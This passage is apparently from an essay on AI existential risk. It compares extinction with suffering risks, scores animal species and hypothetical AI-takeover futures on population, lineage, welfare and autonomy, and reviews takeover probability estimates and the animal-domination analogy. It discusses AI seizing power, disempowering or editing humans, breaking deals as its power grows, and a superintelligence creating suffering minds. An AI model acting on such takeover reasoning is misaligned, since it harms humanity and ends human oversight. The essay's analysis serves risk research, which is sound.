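Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a 10% chance and a value of zero, a future worse than extinction has a 0.1% chance, and a flourishing future has a value of +1. Cutting the chance of extinction to 9%, in favor of the flourishing future, is worth 0.01. Cutting the chance of the terrible future to 0.09%, also in favor of the flourishing one, is worth only 0.0002 if the terrible future is as bad as the flourishing one is good. The two reductions are equally valuable only if the terrible future is 99 times as bad as the flourishing one is good.

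Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, would usually reject a ratio that high for populations of the same size. Suffering-focused writers would often accept it, and some think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Formulas that give suffering extra weight also support a high ratio. So does the view that creating happy people has no value in itself, because on that view preventing extinction matters mainly for the people already alive.

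The belief that good lives can outweigh bad ones could justify serious harm when enough future lives are at stake. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian superintelligence that acts on this estimate and sends out robots that suffer, because painless ones would take longer to design and a single day's delay would lose nearly nine quintillion potential lives. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) similarly warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs.

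But if no amount of happiness can outweigh torture, a single case of it could make a wonderful future worse than an empty one. Most people would reject that conclusion, but they would also reject a paradise that required torturing a trillion minds. They seem to give suffering more weight than happiness without giving it absolute priority, which leaves open how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

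People who are unsure which moral view is right can reach opposite conclusions about what to prioritize. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide argues that nearly every moral view supports preventing extreme suffering, while views differ about what makes a future good, so reducing suffering risks is a safe choice. William MacAskill argues for preventing extinction first, because survivors could work out what matters and act on it. The guide replies that in futures with vast suffering, people with decent values have often lost control and could not act. This reply is convincing for an AI takeover, but less so for pandemics or nuclear war, which leave no AI in charge.

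Another argument for working on s-risks is that they are neglected. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that fewer than 50 people worldwide were explicitly working on them, and the Center on Long-Term Risk sought only $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. An extra researcher may therefore achieve more here than in a crowded field, if the problem can be solved at all.

The two priorities can also conflict. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, points out that measures against one risk may increase another. For example, helping humanity survive and settle space leaves open the possibility of suffering on a larger scale. A measure may also help with only one priority. In Daniel's toy example, an AI that shut itself down after 1,000 years could not keep anyone in misery forever, but it could still kill everyone in its first week.

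## Scoring species and AI futures on all five measures

Someone who counts lineages will think extinction is the worst thing an AI could do to humanity, while someone who counts suffering will think some futures with survivors are worse. Showing the scores side by side makes disagreements like this easier to follow.

In the tables below, every score runs from −2 to 2, and all of them are rough judgments:

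- Population and biomass compare a species with its own past, before people had much power over it. A score of 2 means at least tenfold growth, 0 means little change, and −2 means a loss of more than nine-tenths.
- Lineage runs from 2 for a secure line of descent to −2 for an extinct one.
- Welfare is 0 at the zero point, positive above it and negative below it.
- Autonomy runs from 2 for animals that nobody controls to −2 for animals whose keeper controls almost everything.

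For kept animals, the comparison is with their wild ancestors.

| Species | Population | Biomass | Lineage | Welfare | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chicken | 2: about 9 billion alive at once | 2: roughly 10 Mt | 1: survives only with human care | −1: often lame, dead within weeks | −2: a shed from hatching to slaughter |
| Dog | 2: up to 1 billion | 2: 15–20 Mt | 2: secure | 1: good for most pets, harder for strays | −1: owners settle most matters, though many dogs roam |
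| Horse | 1: about 60 million | 1: nearly 20 Mt | 1: secure in herds, but its wild ancestors are gone | 0: some pampered, some overworked | −1: fences and riders, with some feral herds |
| Wolf | −1: about 200,000 | −1: under 0.01 Mt | 1: survives, but not everywhere it once lived | 0: unknown | 1: runs its own life where people tolerate it |
| Gorilla | −1: around 300,000 and falling | −1: about 0.03 Mt | −1: both species Critically Endangered | 0: unknown | 1: runs its own life in a shrinking forest |
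| Brown rat | 2: perhaps billions | 2: grew with its numbers | 2: secure | −1: short lives, and poison that takes days to kill | 1: no keeper, but many enemies |

Each of the six does well on at least one measure and badly on another. The welfare scores are the least reliable. For wolves and gorillas, a 0 means nobody knows, and a more hopeful view of wild lives would raise the rat's score too. The horse's population score is also a guess, because nobody counted wild horses before people tamed them.

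Scoring the AI futures requires population figures. Suppose the small reserve holds a million people, mass exploitation involves 100 billion, and each of the other futures with survivors has about 8 billion. The baseline for these scores is humanity today.

| Future | Population | Biomass | Lineage | Welfare | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | −2: nobody | −2: nothing | −2: ended | blank | blank |
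| Small reserve | −2: a loss of 99.99% | −2: the same loss | 1: safe while the AI keeps the reserve | 1: fairly good, ordinary lives | 0: self-rule, but only inside the fence |
| Contented pets | 0: as now | 0: as now | 2: secure | 2: healthy and happy | −1: the AI decides everything important |
| Edited humans | 0: as now | 0: as now | 1: continues in altered form | 2: happy by design | −2: the AI chooses even their wishes |
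| Mass exploitation | 2: twelve times today's number | 2: grows with it | 1: lasts while the AI has a use for people | −2: constant suffering | −2: no say in anything |
| Shared rule | 0: as now | 0: as now | 2: secure | 1: good, but with human mistakes | 1: people and AI can each block the other |

People on the reserve get a 0 for autonomy, while gorillas get a 1, because people also make plans for their civilization and would have lost the power to carry them out. The edited humans get a 2 for welfare on a hedonist account, but many objective-list theories would give them a lower score.

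Extinction has no score for welfare or autonomy because it leaves nobody to be happy or free. Scoring its welfare as 0 would treat not existing as neutral, while a −2 would treat it as no better than constant suffering. Most rules for adding up welfare support the 0.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes twelve futures that might follow the race to build human-level AI, and tabulates whether humans exist, are safe, are happy and are in control in each. The futures are fairly easy to sort by who holds power.

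Humans are gone in three of the AI futures. In "conquerors", AI gets rid of people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In "descendants", AI replaces people who have come to see it as their worthy offspring. In "self-destruction", humanity kills itself before anyone builds a superintelligence.

AI has power over living people in five of the futures. A "benevolent dictator" runs society openly, a "protector god" does so in secret, and a "zookeeper" keeps some unhappy humans around. A "gatekeeper" intervenes only to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. In the "libertarian utopia", superintelligences own most of the world but respect human property.

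Humans stay in charge in the remaining four scenarios. The "egalitarian utopia" abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income. In "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use what it invents. In "1984", a surveillance state bans certain AI research, and "reversion" returns people to living like the Amish. Most people in "1984" would be unfree even though humans were in control, so a single score for humanity's autonomy may not show which people have it.

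Tegmark's questions about existence, happiness and control roughly match lineage, welfare and autonomy. He pays little attention to population size. In his zookeeper scenario, the AI keeps "some humans", which could mean fifty or a billion.

Tegmark's question about safety adds to the five measures because a score describes one moment, and a good situation may not last. People in the human-only zones of the libertarian utopia are richer than most people today, and many are quite happy. But he asks why machines that need nothing from humans would keep respecting human property, and notes that falling birthrates alone could end the human species within a few thousand years. The same future might therefore get a 2 for lineage in its first century and a −2 in its fiftieth.

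The benevolent dictator scenario scores close to the contented pets in the table. The AI cures diseases, ends poverty and divides the Earth into sectors for learning, parties, religion and other tastes, in what Tegmark calls "a highly enriched zoo environment". Everybody wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate or execute them. The protector god makes people feel that they control their own destiny. Its subjects would report much more freedom than the dictator's, but they couldn't overrule it either.

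"Conquerors" and "descendants" score the same on all five measures, since both end with no humans. Someone who thinks "descendants" is better must value something else, such as the consent of the last generation or the achievements of its successors.

Others have used fewer measures. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 34 futures by how much control people keep and how well they fare, and notes that most of them involve giving up control. That proportion depends on which futures it includes, so it is not evidence that losing control is likely. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* uses a single scale, from a "strong utopia" that achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value down to outcomes worse than an empty universe. One reader asked which definition of value to use. A single scale still requires choosing what to measure, because the choice is part of defining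 value.

### Ways to combine the measures

The least controversial rule ranks one option above another if the first is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It ranks dogs above broilers and horses, rats above broilers, and wolves above gorillas, but leaves the other 11 of the 15 pairs of species unranked. Among the five futures with survivors, shared rule ranks above the small reserve and contented pets rank above edited humans. The other eight pairs are unranked.

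Another approach is to set a minimum for each measure and reject any future that misses any of them. If the minimums are 1 for lineage, 0 for welfare and −1 for autonomy, the small reserve, contented pets and shared rule all pass. Raising the autonomy minimum to 0 rules out contented pets. Minimums work well for ruling out disasters, but they do not rank the futures that pass, and a future just below one minimum fails however well it scores on the other measures.

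Strict priority ranks the measures and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. If lineage comes first, contented pets and shared rule tie for the top place. The pets win if welfare comes next, and shared rule wins if autonomy does. But a lineage-first rule also ranks mass exploitation above extinction, no matter how much the 100 billion people suffer. A welfare-first rule reverses that ranking, as long as extinction counts as a 0. Under either order, the smallest gain on the first measure outweighs any loss on the others, which is hard to accept.

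Weighted sums allow trade-offs. Each measure gets a weight, and a future's total is:

total = sum over the five measures of (weight × score)

Suppose Ann and Ben both give population a weight of 0.1, biomass 0 and lineage 0.2. Ann gives welfare 0.5 and autonomy 0.2, while Ben gives welfare 0.4 and autonomy 0.3.

| | Contented pets | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.1 |
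| Ben | 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

The first number in each sum comes from lineage, the second from welfare and the third from autonomy. Ann prefers being a contented pet and Ben prefers shared rule, although they agree on every score and two of their weights differ by only a tenth. With these scores, being a contented pet has a higher total than shared rule whenever welfare has more than twice the weight of autonomy.

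Ann and Ben could also change the result by changing the scores. If people governed well enough for shared rule to get a 2 for welfare, shared rule would win as long as autonomy had some weight. If the pets' autonomy were −2, welfare would need more than three times the weight of autonomy for the pets to win.

Weighting all five measures equally counts humanity's size twice, as population and as biomass. With a weight of 1 on each measure, mass exploitation scores 1 in total and the small reserve scores −2, so 100 billion people in constant suffering rank above a million living fairly well. Without biomass, the totals are −1 and 0, and the reserve ranks higher.

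A mixed rule seems most sensible. Minimums for welfare and autonomy would exclude futures in which large numbers offset misery, and a weighted sum could rank the rest. People would still have to agree on the minimums and the weights.

### One forecast, several probabilities

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who debated an AI's kindness with Nate Soares, published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that could make human labor obsolete. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years. All three estimates account for people's efforts to prevent disaster.

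Christiano put the chance of disaster at 20% by headcount and 46% by the quality of humanity's future. If every future in which most people die also counts as irreversibly damaged, that leaves about 26% for futures that are ruined with most people still alive. Of the 20%, 11 points came from takeover and the rest from other causes, such as war with new weapons. He thought roughly half of takeovers would leave most people alive, at least at first. He warned that his numbers were imprecise and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

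In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes more explicitly between dying and losing power. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. His definition of death includes rewiring people without their consent so thoroughly that they become very different people. Much of the "edited humans" future would therefore count as mass death in his figures, even though the population would still be 8 billion. His definition of takeover excludes AIs that gain their power through deals with people and largely keep their side of those deals.

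Several people gave new estimates in 2026, including Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026), he wrote that there is a "meaningful risk" that humanity irreversibly loses control in the very near term. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports his later estimate. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he said that without a slowdown he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That is the chance of an AI being able to take over, while the 10% is the chance of one doing so. If a takeover requires such an AI, the two figures together suggest he thinks it would take over about three times in ten, though he may not have meant them to be combined so precisely.

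Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, sees a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. His estimate is about extinction over ten years, while Christiano's is about control over one year, though headlines could present the two as roughly the same answer. With Greenblatt's ratios, a 10% chance of takeover becomes a 5% chance that a typical person dies and a 2.5% chance of extinction.

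The largest surveys of AI researchers combine death and loss of control in one question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a 2023 survey in which researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to Globaia, the median in the next survey, from December 2024, was 10%.

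A researcher who gives extinction 4% and disempowerment 1% would answer this question with 5%, and so would one who gives them 1% and 4%. The first is mainly worried about humanity dying out, and the second about people living on without power, perhaps very comfortably. The word "similarly" adds to the confusion, because respondents have to decide for themselves whether living like contented pets would be as bad as extinction. A rise in the median from 5% to 10% could reflect growing fear of extinction, growing fear of losing control, or a change in who answered.

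In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The models' agreement with the researchers is not independent evidence because, as Kauk points out, their answers probably reflect published polls and their developers' training choices.

Forecasts of extinction alone can be much lower. Globaia reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong records of predicting world events put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Comparing these figures with the survey's 10% is misleading because the survey includes disempowerment and sets no date.

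### The same mammals, different base rates

Forecasters who use animals as a reference class face the same problem before they consider AI. Freitas Groff (2023) collected reference classes for AI risk, with separate benchmarks for human extinction and for AI capturing the resources available to humanity. He also separated yearly risks, such as an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a single event, such as the arrival of a new technology. Separating extinction from resource capture makes a large difference for mammals.

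| What counts as a bad outcome | What each case is | Rough rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction since 1500 | a species | 1.5% |
| Loss of wild biomass since the 1850s | a tonne of wild mammals | 50–70% |
| Life under a keeper today | a species | under 1% |
| Life under a keeper today | a tonne of mammals other than humans | about 92% |
| Domination in Pettit's sense | a land species | nearly 100% |

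The first two rates come from the extinction lists and biomass estimates discussed earlier. The third is so low because people have domesticated only a few dozen of the world's roughly 6,000 mammal species. The fourth is the share of non-human mammal biomass that belongs to domesticated animals. Humans and their domesticated mammals weigh about 1,100 Mt, of which humans are roughly 400 Mt. That leaves about 700 Mt of domesticated mammals and 60 Mt of wild ones, so the share is 700 ÷ 760, or 92%. The last rate is high because people could clear almost any forest or hunt almost any land mammal, and the animals have no way to contest it.

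The chance that a mammal has lost its freedom is therefore under 1%, about 92% or nearly 100%, depending on how we define freedom and whether we count species or tonnes. Weight is an odd unit for freedom, since one cow counts for more than thousands of mice. Counting individuals would give yet another result, because most mammals are small wild animals such as bats and mice.

Whether to count species or individuals depends on the question about humans. Species are the natural unit for estimating whether humanity survives, because humanity is one species. A person who wants to know how they and their children would live should care more about individuals, and about which animals the AI would treat people like. The time scales of these rates also don't carry over to AI, because human power over other mammals grew over thousands of years, while many researchers expect AI to overtake people within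 decades or sooner.

### Whether animals are a fair comparison

Joe Carlsmith objects that chimpanzees did not design humans. No dominated animal had any say in what the species that dominated it would be like. AI developers choose what their systems learn from, test them before release and can withdraw those that misbehave. Tegmark similarly argues that it would make sense to ask what will happen if alien ships were approaching, but that people should ask what they want to happen with AI because they are building it.

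The objection weakens any direct inference from how chimpanzees have fared, but it does not show that humans will do better. Being the designer helps only to the extent that the design works, and it does not always work. Tegmark observes that people use birth control even though their genes "built" them to reproduce, and that gratitude to one's creator is a human trait that machines may lack. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

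Unlike chickens, humans can also bargain. They could offer an AI their cooperation while it still needed them, which might secure a good outcome before the gap in power grew too wide. But a deal lasts only if both sides have a reason to keep it. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them as its power grew. Those nations had languages, laws and leaders that enabled them to negotiate, so their history may be a better guide to bargaining with AI than the history of any animal species.

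A weaker species can gain by being useful to a stronger one, but in the species table usefulness predicts population much better than it predicts welfare or autonomy. Dogs, horses and chickens all multiplied because people had a use for them. All three have positive scores for population and negative scores for autonomy, and their welfare scores differ widely. An AI that needed human workers might keep a great many of them, but that alone would be no reason to expect them to live well.

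A less discussed weakness is that nearly every case in the record has the same dominant power. All six thousand mammal species are dealing with humans, who eat meat, keep pets, fear predators and find baby animals appealing. The record therefore covers many dominated species but only about one dominant power. Using it to predict how a different power would behave would be a bit like predicting how a new landlord will behave from thousands of tenants who all rented from the same person.

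Other species also dominate animals, but they are a poor match for AI. Some ants herd aphids for the sugary liquid they excrete. The ants protect the aphids from ladybugs but also eat some of them and bite the wings off others to stop them from leaving. The aphids gain protection and lose freedom, much like farm animals, even though their keepers are very different. But ants do not plan, read or learn from human writing, so their behavior is weak evidence of what an AI would want.
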